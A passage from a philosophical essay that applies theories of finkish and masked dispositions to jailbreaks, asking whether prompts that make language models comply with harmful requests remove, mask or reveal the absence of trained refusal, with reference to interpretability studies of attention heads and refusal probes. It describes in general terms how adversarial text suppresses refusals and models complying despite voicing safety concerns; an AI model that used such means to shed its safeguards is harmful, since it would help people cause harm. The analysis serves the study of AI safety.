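Similarly, the weights may remain disposed throughout to turn certain activations into a refusal. If the altering text prevents those activations from arising, this disposition does not manifest. The conversation can therefore lose its disposition to refuse even though the weights stay the same.

### Disposed in two opposite ways

Text that removes the basis of refusal has no effect until the model processes it, so whatever removes that basis is at least partly inside the conversation. It would therefore be an intrinsic fink. Some philosophers think intrinsic finks are impossible, but Lewis accepts them.

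Lewis describes a glass with two intrinsic properties, B and B*. B is a causal basis for breaking when struck. B* is a causal basis for losing B when struck, and so for not breaking. The glass is therefore disposed to break if struck and also disposed not to break if struck. Only the disposition to break is finkish. He calls this result surprising but unobjectionable.

In a language model, B would be the basis of refusal, and B* would be whatever property makes the model lose B when given certain text. In-context learning is a natural candidate for B*, because it lets examples in the context change how the model responds. A conversation could have both properties before the user types anything. It would then be finkishly disposed to refuse a prompt containing such text, and non-finkishly disposed to comply with it.

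Two dispositions can also conflict without either removing the other. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) discusses two examples from the philosopher Randolph Clarke. In one, a strong man acquires a property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. This is a fink, because he loses his strength. In the other, a boy who can score a touchdown tends to drop the ball while running. This is a mask, because dropping the ball stops him from scoring but doesn't remove his ability to score.

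Many attacks on language models might work like the dropped ball. Millière argues that most of them exploit conflicts between norms that developers train into a model, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the disposition to be helpful overrides the disposition to avoid harm but leaves it intact, the attack has masked safe behavior. The attack is a fink only if it makes the model lose the basis of refusal.

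Kittle also asks when it makes sense to say that one thing has opposed dispositions. A healthy bird has weight, but it seems absurd to say that it is disposed to fall out of the sky and that its ability to fly masks this. Kittle answers that it depends on the circumstances and on how reliably the response must follow. The bird may well be disposed to fall in a vacuum. But if it must fly in 90 percent of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall in those same circumstances only if falling in 10 percent of cases is enough.

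On a test of frequency, a conversation can't be disposed both to refuse prompts with altering text and to comply with them, because it can't do both most of the time. If it nearly always complies, it is disposed only to comply. Lewis's analysis allows both dispositions because the disposition to refuse depends on what the conversation would do if it kept the basis of refusal. Anyone who claims that a conversation has both dispositions therefore needs evidence from retention tests, since the frequency of refusals could only be evidence against the claim.

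### When one basis replaces another

An input might also remove one basis of refusal and supply another. Lewis describes a glass that, if struck, would lose one basis of its fragility but gain another. This glass isn't finkishly fragile in the sense that would make it a counterexample to the simple conditional analysis, because it is fragile and would break if struck. Lewis therefore specifies that a finkishly fragile glass would lose its basis *and would not gain a substitute*. Finkishness belongs primarily to particular bases, and a thing can lose one of them without losing the disposition.

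Suppose that an unusual prompt stops a model from recognizing a request as harmful, but the model refuses anyway because it recognizes the prompt as an attack. The refusal now has a different basis, but an observer may conclude that the original one survived. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the original basis is robust. The change of basis matters even to developers who care only whether the model refuses. If it refuses only because the attack looks odd, a more ordinary-looking attack might succeed.

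The same uncertainty applies to the defense that Chen and colleagues tested. They interpret their added example as moving the request's representation back toward the region associated with refusal. The original basis may have returned, or the example may have supplied a substitute that leads to the same region.

### A loss that ends with the conversation

A critic might object that the model never lost its disposition to refuse, because it will refuse the same request in a new conversation. The sorcerer's spell, by contrast, might leave his glass sturdy forever.

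But Lewis doesn't require a finkish disposition to disappear permanently. He begins by pointing out that dispositions come and go. Annoyances can make a man irascible, and peace and quiet can soothe him again. Similarly, the device could reconnect Martin's wire to its generator when the conductor moves away. The wire would then be live again, but it would still have been dead during the contact.

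Text that alters a model usually stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, like a conductor that nobody takes away. This would explain why the loss of safe behavior can last through many replies without affecting a new conversation.

The objection also assumes that the weights are the bearer. If the bearer is the running conversation, a refusal in a new conversation doesn't show that the old one has recovered. The new conversation is like a second, unstruck glass from the same production line. To find out whether the original loss is reversible, an experimenter could delete the altering text from the old conversation and repeat the request. A return to refusing would be consistent with either a fink that has stopped acting or a mask that has been removed, like packing taken off a glass.

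### A loss that only some inputs cause

A more serious objection is that models still refuse most plain harmful requests. Martin's device cuts the power whenever a conductor touches the wire, but only some harmful prompts have a comparable effect on a model.

Suppose an electro-fink reacts only to copper. The wire conducts when steel touches it and goes dead when copper does. It seems reasonable to say that the wire is live, and that its disposition to conduct is finkish with respect to copper. Similarly, a model's disposition to refuse might be finkish with respect to certain inputs. That would support the claim that a particular prompt finkishly removed safe behavior, but not the unqualified claim that the model's safe behavior is finkish.

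An analysis by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this reply some support. On their account, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. A glass can therefore be fragile even though it would survive in the few cases that involve a fink. By this standard, a model's refusals of plain requests are evidence that it has a disposition to refuse, which an input could remove.

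A model can have both a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests and a strong tendency to comply with those that come with altering text, if such requests are a small enough share of the total. Suppose that 5 percent of harmful requests come with altering text, and that the model complies with 90 percent of those. It could still refuse about 95 percent of harmful requests overall. This example counts against Kittle's view that it is absurd to ascribe two strong opposed dispositions to one thing when the circumstances of one fall within those of the other.

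Deciding which cases to count is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proportions are hard to define precisely when there are infinitely many possible cases. With language models, the proportion also depends on who writes the prompts. A model may refuse nearly all the harmful requests that ordinary users send and comply with most of those from a determined attacker. If we count only prompts with effective altering text, the proportion of refusals is close to zero, and on Manley and Wasserman's account the model never had a disposition to refuse such prompts. The fink view is therefore more plausible as the claim that certain inputs remove a general disposition to refuse harmful requests.

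## The view that safe behavior is masked while the trained weights persist

A glass that survives a fall because of its packing is still fragile, and it will break if it is dropped again without the packing. Similarly, if a prompt leads a language model to comply with a harmful request, the model will probably refuse the same request when it is sent by itself in a new conversation, although nobody has retrained the model in the meantime. On the masking view, the model had the basis of refusal all along, and the prompt only kept that basis from taking effect.

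### The argument from unchanged weights

Safety training adjusts a model's weights, so its lasting effects must be in the weights. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They found evidence that fine-tuning had combined representations of specific kinds of harm, learned in pre-training, into a general representation of harmful requests. This general representation becomes active only when the model reads something relevant, but the weights store the ability to form it.

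The argument for masking then takes three steps:

1. Safety training gave the weights a property that joins with a harmful request to cause a refusal.
2. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so they keep this property. (Some experimental systems do update their weights in use, but ordinary chatbots don't.)
3. When a prompt leads the model to comply, the basis of refusal is therefore still there, and something else must have prevented the refusal.

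The refusal in a new conversation fits this argument, because starting a new conversation doesn't change the weights. But a defender of the fink view will reply that the new conversation has its own activations, so the argument depends on the assumption that the basis of safe behavior lies in the weights.

Masking also applies more easily than finking to text that comes before the harmful request. If the request alone is the stimulus, such text can't be a fink, but it can still be a mask, because a mask can be in place before the stimulus arrives. Bird points out that someone can take an antidote before swallowing the poison.

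Unchanged weights may not be enough to show that a prompt only masks a model's disposition to refuse. Suppose a user asks a model to reply in French for the rest of a conversation. The weights stay the same, but it is natural to say that the conversation is now disposed to continue in French. The weights also hold whatever enables a model to comply with harmful requests, and this persists through every refusal, so one could also say that ordinary conversations mask a disposition to comply. Anyone who prefers to say that the prompt masks a disposition to refuse has to explain what counts as interference.

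### How masks and antidotes work

Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, gives the example of a glass cup with packing inside it. When a blow breaks an unprotected cup, a few bonds break first, then the cup deforms, and then many bonds break and the cup shatters. The packing stops the cup from deforming, so it doesn't shatter.

Bird's antidotes also interrupt a process. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* quotes his original definition, in which an antidote breaks the causal chain leading to the response. In a later example, he imagines a row of a hundred dominoes in which knocking over the first would bring down the last. If someone takes away the 29th, the last domino stays up, although the first falls as easily as ever.

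Neither philosopher discusses language models, but refusal plausibly has stages too. The model has to represent the request as harmful, carry this information to the point where the reply begins, and produce the words of a refusal. A prompt that blocked one of the later stages would resemble Johnston's packing. There is evidence that models often still represent a request as harmful when they answer it.

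Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found something close to this in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely the model was to refuse. In several models with poor safety records, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request, leveled off about as high as in safer models, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer.

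Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention mechanism. When they switched off 3 percent of the heads, the attack success rate fell below 10 percent. They did this without retraining the models to refuse, which suggests that the models already had much of what refusal requires.

The probe's readings are less convincing than the effect of switching off the heads. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests that models refused and ordinary requests that models answered, so a high reading might mean only that the model had detected harm, not that it was about to refuse. Both interpretations are compatible with masking, but the first doesn't support the claim that the model was on its way to a refusal.

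### The argument from the vibrating glass

Experimenters who compare a model before and after an altering prompt will find, as Chen and colleagues did, that its activations have changed. This change could be taken as evidence that the prompt has removed something. The masking view's best reply comes from the last part of *Finkish Dispositions*, where Lewis explains why a glass can't break without first bending and vibrating.

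Lewis points out that a struck glass whose intrinsic character didn't change at all would astonish a sufficiently knowledgeable observer. He concludes that an ordinary glass has a disposition to astonish such people, though an extremely finkish one. The basis of the disposition is the glass's entire intrinsic character, so any blow destroys the disposition.

Lewis was writing about glass, but a model computes new activations for every word it reads, whether it refuses or complies. If the basis of refusal were the whole state of a conversation's activations, the next token would destroy it. The disposition to refuse would then be finkish, but so would the disposition to add two numbers correctly. To show that a prompt has removed the basis of refusal, a defender of the fink view has to identify a narrower property and show that the conversation has lost it.

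*First Token Matters* (2026) examines how reasoning models begin their responses to harmful requests, and groups the responses by whether they turned out to be harmful. In the model's later layers, agreeable opening words such as "Okay" moved toward the top of the ranking in both groups. Since this change also occurred when the model went on to respond safely, it can't be enough to explain the harmful responses. Someone who looked only at the harmful responses might think the change had ended the model's disposition to refuse.

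### Which changes prevent a refusal?

The vibrating glass changes without losing its fragility, because vibration is part of how it breaks. Other changes do reduce fragility. Lewis mentions that glassblowers anneal a new joint, treating it with heat so that it breaks less easily.

Experimenters can make the same distinction in a model by blocking a change and counting refusals. Refusals should become rarer if the change helps produce refusal, and more common if it prevents refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that removing a particular set of attention heads reduced refusal significantly more than removing heads at random. Yin and colleagues found heads whose removal made refusal more common.

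Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared both kinds of process on the same questions. They gave two small models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. For open-ended questions that a model tended to refuse, the probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually from layer to layer. In the multiple-choice format, this rise didn't occur, and the model settled on an answer letter partway through its layers.

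In one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, they then switched off the ten heads that contributed most to producing the letter. The probability of a refusal's first word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads made little difference. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the correct letter still had a probability of about 0.64, and the effect was weaker in the other model, so those heads can account for only a small part of the missing refusals.

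Even a much larger effect would not show that the heads were masking refusal. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, by Handfield and Bird, describes a fire in a fireplace that will burn the house down if it gets too hot. A heat detector might set off a sprinkler that puts the fire out, which is a fink because the fire loses its disposition to destroy the house. Or the detector might drop steel plates around the fireplace, which is a mask because the fire keeps burning behind them. Disabling either device would let the house burn down, so someone would have to look at the fire to find out which device the house has.

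If switching off a set of attention heads restores refusals, the heads may have been removing the basis for refusing or blocking its effects. A retention test can help distinguish the two. Holding that basis in place with the heads left on should restore refusals only if the heads were removing it.

An input may sometimes be both a fink and a mask. Handfield and Bird describe firefighters who spray a building with water. The water soaks the building, so it is no longer disposed to burn down, and also interferes with the fire. They see no objection to calling this both a fink and a mask. A prompt could likewise weaken the basis of a model's refusal and keep what remains of that basis from producing one.

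### Lewis's doubt about masks

Lewis's analysis doesn't allow for masks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break, so the analysis implies that it isn't disposed to break when struck. Lewis responded by describing the stimulus more exactly, for instance as taking a poison without its antidote. He thought the choice between this and talking of masks might be only a difference between "styles of book-keeping". He added that even people who prefer to talk of masks will presumably agree that the poison has the more exactly described disposition.

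If a language model refuses harmful requests except when some prompts interfere, its behavior can be described in two ways. We can call the model safe and say that it has a general disposition to refuse harmful requests, which those prompts mask. Or we can call it safe only without such prompts and say that its disposition is to refuse harmful requests that come without them. Both descriptions can fit every reply the model gives.

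Which description is more useful depends partly on who is asking. In an example that *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* adapts from the philosopher Fisher, a factory worker wraps some vases in foam, and a vandal in too much of a hurry to unwrap them tries to smash them and fails. The worker is right that the vases are disposed to break when struck, and the vandal is right that they aren't, because the worker means the vases without the foam and the vandal means the vases with it. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether safety training had any effect can ask how the model behaves without prompts that interfere. A company about to release the model needs to ask how it behaves with them, since some users will send such prompts.

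Bird gives two reasons to think that the choice of description matters. One is that the more exact description explains less. Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but does nothing against snake venom. Suppose someone takes dimercaprol and then dies of a cobra bite. We can explain the death by saying that the venom is poisonous, but not by saying that it is disposed to kill people who have taken no antidote to any poison, because this person had taken one.

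The same could happen with a model, though Bird doesn't discuss this. A prompt might get a model to answer questions about one kind of harm while the model still refuses questions about another. A general disposition to refuse, masked for some requests, can explain the remaining refusals, but a disposition to refuse when no altering text is present can't, because the prompt contains such text.

Bird's other reason is that nobody can list every antidote, and antidotes might have nothing in common except that they work. Nobody can list every prompt that prevents a refusal either, so a developer who calls a model "safe when nothing interferes" has not specified the conditions under which it is safe.

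The choice also matters if dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that exact duplicates have the same ones. Choi argues in *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) that Lewis's method answers Bird's examples, but not if we also assume that dispositions are intrinsic. Two copies of a model's weights are exact duplicates, even if one is processing an altering prompt and the other a plain request. If the weights are the bearer and their dispositions are intrinsic, either both copies are disposed to refuse a given request or neither is.

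### A mask inside the model

Johnston defines a mask as extrinsic to the thing whose disposition it masks, like the packing around a glass or the antidote to a poison. But text that alters a model's behavior has no effect until the model processes it, and the model's own computation then blocks the refusal. Millière similarly observes that attacks based on conflicting norms use a model's trained dispositions against the purpose of the training.

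A mask's location matters because, if masks can be internal, we seem to have to attribute dispositions to things that lack them. Aluminum has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but a layer of oxide forms on its surface and protects it. Choi thinks it absurd to conclude that aluminum is disposed to rust and that the oxide masks this. Handfield and Bird compare two people who drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to the milk, which masks the intolerance. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he has a masked intolerance. Handfield and Bird conclude that a thing with an intrinsic mask for a disposition doesn't have that disposition.

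Other philosophers accept intrinsic masks. Ashwell argues in *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who believes in masks should accept intrinsic ones too. Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with a skin that people can't digest. The berry is harmless if swallowed whole, but peeling it wouldn't make it poisonous, because the poison was there already.

A defender of masking could also reply that the mask is outside the bearer. If the bearer is the weights, the prompt and the activations are both outside it, even though the activations are inside the running model. Johnston gives a similar example of a transparent object whose green surface never looks green because orange light shines from the object's interior. The light comes from inside the object but is extrinsic to the surface, which is the part that is green.

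This reply is less convincing where attention heads block refusal. The heads that Yin and colleagues switched off get their function from their weights, which are as permanent as those that support refusal. The defender would have to say that only some of the weights bear the disposition to refuse.

Handfield and Bird show that whether something has a disposition can depend on which parts are counted. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but a fail-safe mechanism will drop boron rods into it if the radiation rises too high. The uranium by itself keeps its disposition throughout. The uranium and the raised rods together have the disposition finkishly, because the mechanism would lower the rods. The uranium, rods and mechanism together are not disposed to melt down at all. In the same way, the parts of a model that support refusal might keep their disposition while other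 parts block it. But people use the whole model, and on Handfield and Bird's account, a model that reliably blocks its own refusals of certain prompts isn't disposed to refuse them.

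## The view that the model never had the disposition it seems to lose

A watch that keeps water out down to 30 meters and leaks at 40 was only ever water-resistant to some depth in between, so it doesn't lose its water resistance on the way down. A language model that complies with a harmful request at the end of an unusual prompt may be similar. Perhaps it was disposed to refuse only some kinds of harmful prompt, and this was never one of them. If so, the prompt didn't remove or mask a disposition to refuse it, because the model never had one.

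In the dispute about intrinsic finks, some philosophers think that a thing isn't disposed to give a response if it has a lasting internal feature that stops that response. Their position supports this view, since whatever stops the refusal is at least partly inside the model.

### The enchanted glass

Lewis's sorcerer stands beside a fragile glass and waits for someone to strike it. Handfield and Bird change the story so that the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance. The enchantment gives the glass an extra intrinsic property that would make it lose its fragile molecular structure as soon as anything struck it. Handfield and Bird think that this glass isn't fragile, even though it still has the molecular structure of an ordinary glass. In their view, the sorcerer has removed the causal basis of its fragility by adding something to it.

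Choi explains the difference between the two glasses with two questions, which Handfield sets out in *Unfinkable dispositions*. The first is whether the thing would give the response if it underwent the stimulus. The second is whether there is a possible exact duplicate, subject to the same laws of nature, that clearly has the disposition. Neither glass would break, but a duplicate of the guarded glass with no sorcerer nearby is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass has no clearly fragile duplicate, because every exact duplicate carries the same enchantment.

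Handfield also thinks that when we call something fragile, we are describing its whole intrinsic state, not just a part of it such as its molecular structure. Adding an intrinsic "fink" changes that state, and so changes the basis of the disposition. He gives the example of an unarmored soldier whom a sorcerer has enchanted to grow scales before any blow lands. It seems right to say that the soldier is no longer vulnerable.

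Handfield doesn't deny that a thing can have an internal feature that would remove one of its other properties. Choi imagines a triangle whose strange substance makes it turn into a rectangle when someone starts to count its corners. It is a triangle until then. Choi and Handfield think dispositions differ from shapes in this respect, though Handfield admits the case for this rests on intuitions about a few examples.

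### Batfink

Clarke, Fara, Everett and Ashwell all reject this conclusion, as does Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*. Clarke's example is a strong man who loses his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. According to Tugby, the reasoning behind such examples is that the man has the same muscles as other strong people, and muscles make people strong. An internal fink also plays the same causal role as an external one. If a glass can stay fragile with a sorcerer standing next to it, it is unclear why it couldn't stay fragile with the sorcerer inside it.

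Choi replies that this reasoning would give things absurd dispositions. Aluminum would be disposed to rust, with its protective oxide masking that disposition. We might even have to say that a brick is disposed to roll downhill, because it would roll without its outer parts.

Fara answers that a mask leaves the disposition in place only if the mask is temporary. Suppose lemons give someone a stomach-ache, but a glass of milk prevents it for a while. Fara thinks this person is still disposed to get a stomach-ache from lemons just after drinking the milk, but would lose the disposition after an operation that fixed the problem for good. A brick's corners are permanent, so on this view they don't mask a disposition to roll. Choi then imagines a brick that keeps changing between a rectangular block and a sphere. Its corners are temporary, but it still isn't disposed to roll while it has them.

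Handfield and Bird also doubt the milk example, because milk in someone's stomach may be no more intrinsic to that person than a person is to the office they sit in. But even if they accept Fara's point, they need only change their argument slightly, to claim that a *relatively permanent* intrinsic fink or mask excludes the disposition.

Ashwell, who gives the example of a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin, raises the different problem of why a thing with no dangerous disposition would need a safeguard. Tugby develops this with a robot called Batfink, which carries enough charge to kill a person but is safe to touch because a modulator disconnects its battery at the moment of contact. Is Batfink disposed to electrocute people?

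If someone detaches the modulator and changes nothing else, Batfink is now plainly disposed to electrocute people. Anyone who thinks that it wasn't before has to explain where the new disposition came from, when the only change is that Batfink lacks a modulator. Even if we say that it also has a new total structure, consisting of its remaining parts *and nothing more*, those parts were there already, so the "nothing more" would have to account for the new disposition. Tugby follows the philosophers David Armstrong and George Molnar in holding that an absence can't ground a disposition, even partly. He concludes that it is simpler to say that Batfink had the disposition all along and that the modulator finked it.

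He turns this into a test. A thing has an intrinsically finkable disposition if two conditions hold:

- it has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition; and
- someone could physically remove the supposed fink without otherwise making any positive change to the thing.

The test deals with most of Choi's examples. Nobody can remove aluminum's protective behavior without turning the metal into something else, such as an alloy, which has new positive properties. A brick doesn't have a spherical part in the ordinary sense of "part", any more than a garden wall has butterfly-shaped parts. Tugby accepts that a flying bird is disposed to fall, since it has to work constantly to stay up.

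The weak point is the claim about absences, since Lewis lets an absence be part of a causal basis. A corked bottle of wine has a part, the open-necked bottle with wine in it, that we would ordinarily think is disposed to spill when tipped, and pulling the cork adds only an absence. Tugby's test therefore implies that the corked bottle is disposed to spill when tipped. Tugby could accept this and say it is why the bottle needs a cork. But it seems at least as natural to say that a bottle becomes liable to spill when someone opens it.

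### In-context learning as a lasting feature

None of these philosophers discusses language models, but their arguments have consequences for such models. During training, a model acquires the ability to learn from examples in its context. This ability is stored in the weights and is present in every conversation, so it is intrinsic and relatively permanent, like the enchantment on the glass.

If Handfield and Bird are right, a model that would learn from a certain prompt to comply with harmful requests isn't disposed to refuse that prompt, even before anyone types it. Developers who describe the model as disposed to refuse harmful requests would be overestimating the range of inputs for which this is true.

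One could reply, with Fara, that a prompt's effect is temporary because it disappears in a new conversation, much as the milk wears off. This is true of what the model picks up from a particular prompt, but the ability to pick it up is permanent and exists before the prompt arrives. Fara's point is more useful when the altering text is already in the context and a plain harmful request follows. One can then say that the weights are still disposed to produce a refusal of that request and that the earlier text temporarily masks this disposition. Even this is doubtful if the bearer of the disposition is the conversation, because the text usually stays in the context until the conversation ends.

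Tugby's test is unlikely to help either. A model probably uses much the same machinery to learn from examples as to work out what a user is asking for, so removing it would leave a very different model. In this respect, in-context learning is more like aluminum's oxide than Batfink's modulator. The attention heads that Yin and colleagues switched off are more like the modulator, because switching them off made refusals more common without any retraining. By Tugby's standard, those models may well have been disposed to refuse all along. But those heads suppressed refusals in reasoning models, and separate experiments would be needed to find out whether anything so easily detached is involved when a model learns from a long prompt.

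A defender of masking might still say that the disposition belongs to the part of the model that supports refusal. Handfield and Bird discuss a similar proposal about a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. Its processor could add larger numbers, so perhaps the calculator is disposed to add any two numbers, and its display and memory merely prevent it from doing so. They ask why the processor alone, rather than the processor and memory together, should settle what the whole calculator is disposed to do, a question they call the privileging problem.

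They mention that biological function might solve the problem for brains. The counterpart for a language model would presumably be whatever its developers trained it to do. But they trained it to be helpful as well as harmless, so appealing to function doesn't obviously favor the parts that support refusal.

Handfield and Bird also point out that a component may not have the same kind of disposition as the whole. Without memory to hold the digits, the processor's work doesn't look much like adding long numbers. Similarly, a component that turns a representation of harm into the opening words of a refusal doesn't take requests as input, so it is hard to see how it could be disposed to refuse them.

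### A model that has read nothing

For a model that is loaded but hasn't yet read any text, Lewis's analysis seems to lead to the same conclusion as Handfield and Bird's argument. His analysis might be expected to favor the view that the prompt removes the basis of refusal, since he accepts intrinsic finks. But the stimulus here is a whole prompt, altering text followed by a harmful request, and we know that the model would comply with it.

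1. The model has no activations yet, so any causal basis for refusing this prompt must lie in its weights.
2. Reading the prompt wouldn't change the weights, so the model would keep that basis throughout.
3. The model would comply anyway.
4. So it has no property B of which it is true that, if the model read the prompt and kept B, then B and the prompt would together cause a refusal.
5. On Lewis's analysis, the model is therefore not disposed to refuse this prompt.

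The fourth step depends on how *Finkish Dispositions* treats conditionals. Lewis can count a finkishly fragile glass as fragile because supposing that it is struck *and keeps its basis* involves a more remote possibility than supposing only that it is struck. If the stimulus would not remove the basis, both suppositions describe the same situation, in which the model complies.

The same reasoning doesn't count against a disposition to refuse plain harmful requests, because the model keeps its weights when it reads such requests, and it does refuse them. The derivation also doesn't apply directly to a conversation already under way or to a model that has processed a developer's standing instructions, because in both cases there are activations that could form part of the disposition's basis.

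A defender of the fink view can reply that the disposition's basis is a working link between recognizing harm and refusing. The weights realize this link, but it can stop working while the weights stay the same. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the link is.

It might be an arrangement of the weights, such as the connections that carry information about harm to the point where the reply begins. But then the model still has that arrangement after reading the altering text, so the derivation still holds.

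The link might instead be the property of being such that harmful requests lead to refusals. A model loses this property when it reads altering text. But if it kept the property while reading the harmful request, it would refuse as a matter of logic. The property therefore doesn't help cause the refusal, so Lewis's ban on properties like *either not having been struck or breaking* excludes it. Friend and Kimpton-Nye describe a related problem in *Dispositions and Powers*. We can explain why a patient fell asleep by saying that the medicine was soporific, but not why the medicine makes people sleepy, since that is what "soporific" means. To explain the medicine's effect, we need to know that it is an opioid.

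A more promising option is to identify the link with the weights together with the absence of a particular pattern of activations, which we can describe without mentioning refusal. A model that has read nothing has this property. Altering text could remove it by producing the pattern, and only an experiment could show whether the model would refuse if the pattern stayed absent. Lewis allows absences in a causal basis, so this version of the link satisfies his conditions. This version also exposes a gap in the first step of the derivation, because a model with no activations has not only its weights but also the intrinsic property of lacking certain activations, which it can lose by reading.

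This reply makes dispositions too easy to have. Suppose a user asks a model to answer in verse. Before reading the request, the model has its weights but lacks the activations the request would produce. If it read the request and still lacked them, it would presumably answer in prose. By the reply's reasoning, the model therefore has a finkish disposition to answer in prose when asked for verse. Lewis might accept this result, since he accepted that the glass was disposed to astonish observers, but he added that this wasn't its most noteworthy disposition. If a model is disposed to refuse an altering prompt only in the way it is disposed to answer in prose when asked for verse, the disposition is a weak safeguard.

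The defender also can't combine this reply with Tugby's argument for intrinsic finks, because the reply requires an absence to be part of the basis of refusal, and Tugby's argument depends on the claim that absences can't be part of such a basis.

### Does shallow mean absent?

Millière reaches a similar-sounding conclusion from evidence about how developers train models. He argues that training on human preferences gives models only shallow dispositions to behave safely, and he means two things by "shallow".

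One is that the training leaves unwanted capacities in the model and makes them harder to reach with ordinary prompts. He cites evidence that the training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies to sensitive requests, and that a little further fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless examples, can bring the harmful behavior back. This doesn't show that the disposition to refuse is absent. Handfield and Bird observe that someone can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke. Similarly, a model can be capable of giving harmful help but disposed not to. Nor does the ease of removing a disposition show that it is absent, since finkish dispositions are very easy to remove.

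The other meaning, which Millière considers more important, is that the training reinforces particular patterns of input and output that generalize only to similar inputs. A model trained to refuse to help build a bomb will typically refuse to help build a missile too, but it may not refuse a request that an attacker has framed in an unforeseen way. Developers can train the model to resist each new attack as they discover it, which Millière compares to an endless game of whack-a-mole. For prompts unlike anything in the training data, "shallow" does seem to mean "absent", as with the watch at 40 meters.

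Yet this can't be the whole of Millière's account, because he also describes attacks in which a trained disposition to be helpful overrides a trained disposition to avoid harm, which must therefore be present. He supports his account with examples from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose written reasoning sometimes included a safety concern before the model complied. This could mean that a disposition to avoid harm was present but overridden. But Millière thinks the stated concerns had little causal effect on the final answers. If so, they are weak evidence of a disposition to refuse.

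He proposes training models to weigh conflicting norms explicitly. He regards OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches models to reason about written safety policies before answering, as a promising start. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model trained this way, did better than GPT-4o on one benchmark of attacks but still failed to defend against 28 percent of them. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

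Millière's comparison with people suggests that we should be cautious about treating failures as proof that a disposition was missing. He argues that people resist manipulation better than models do because they can stop and deliberate, but that they too give in under time pressure or stress. An employee who has protected confidential files for years may hand one over to a convincing impostor with an urgent deadline. Most of us would say that this employee was disposed to protect the files and failed on this occasion, not that they had only ever been disposed to protect them from less convincing people.

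### Dispositions as a matter of degree

Part of the disagreement is about how reliably a thing must respond to count as having a disposition. According to *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, Choi holds that a thing has a disposition only if it gives the response in every ordinary case in which it undergoes the stimulus. By that standard, a model that complies with even one ordinary harmful prompt isn't disposed to refuse harmful prompts.

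Manley and Wasserman's account is less strict, because it requires the response only in a suitable proportion of cases. They start from the fact that we compare dispositions. One glass can be more disposed to break than another, but a conditional such as "it would break if struck" is either true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they therefore count a thing as more disposed to respond if it responds in a larger proportion of cases. Each case is a completely specific scenario that settles everything causally relevant to the response. For a language model, this would include the exact wording of the prompt, the text before it and the software's random choices among tokens.

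Two imaginary models, X and Y, are tested on the same 1,000 harmful prompts, 10 of which contain altering text. X refuses all 990 plain prompts and complies with the other 10, so it refuses 99 percent of the set. Y refuses 70 percent of both kinds, and therefore 70 percent of the set. On this set, X is much more disposed to refuse than Y.

Now let *a* be the share of prompts that contain altering text, *p* a model's refusal rate for plain prompts and *q* its refusal rate for prompts with altering text. Its overall refusal rate is (1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*. For X, this is 1 − *a*. For Y, it is always 70 percent. The ranking depends entirely on *a*:

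| Share of prompts with altering text | Model X refuses | Model Y refuses | More disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 70% | X |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | Neither |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | Y |
| 100% | 0% | 70% | Y |

Neither model changes from one row to the next. To say which model is more disposed to refuse, we have to decide which cases count and how much weight to give them. Manley and Wasserman leave this decision partly to context. A test set of 1,000 prompts avoids having to compare infinitely many possible cases, but only because somebody has chosen the prompts.

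An example from Kittle suggests that the two rankings needn't conflict. Ally, a metallurgist, sorts metal rods by whether they are disposed to break when dropped. Her laboratory is 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, and some rods that break there would survive a fall in her kitchen. "Disposed to break when dropped" means something different in the two places, so a rod doesn't lose a disposition when she takes it home. Likewise, X can be more disposed than Y to refuse the kind of harmful requests that ordinary users send, and less disposed to refuse the kind that attackers send.

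The required proportion also depends on our purposes. Kittle suggests that a young football player who succeeds 30 percent of the time might count as disposed to score a touchdown, since even the best players often fail. The standard for refusals has to be far higher because, as Millière points out, an attacker can keep trying. If someone drew 100 prompts at random and independently from the first test set, there would be about a 63 percent chance that X would comply with at least one.

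The philosopher Barbara Vetter has proposed a variant in which a disposition has no stimulus. On her account, a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough proportion of all the relevant cases. The account fits refusal poorly unless the response is defined as refusing *something harmful*. Otherwise, the model most disposed to refuse would be one that refuses every request, including requests for bread recipes.

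The proportion account fits the comparison with the watch as long as the weights bear the disposition. X was always strongly disposed to refuse harmful prompts in general and never disposed to refuse those with altering text, and nothing anyone types changes this. But we can also apply the account to a single conversation by counting the possible next messages. Suppose the model would refuse 99 out of 100 plain harmful requests at the start of a conversation, but only 10 out of 100 after some altering text. The conversation has then lost much of a disposition to refuse plain requests that it really had.

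## Whether reading an input erases anything inside the model

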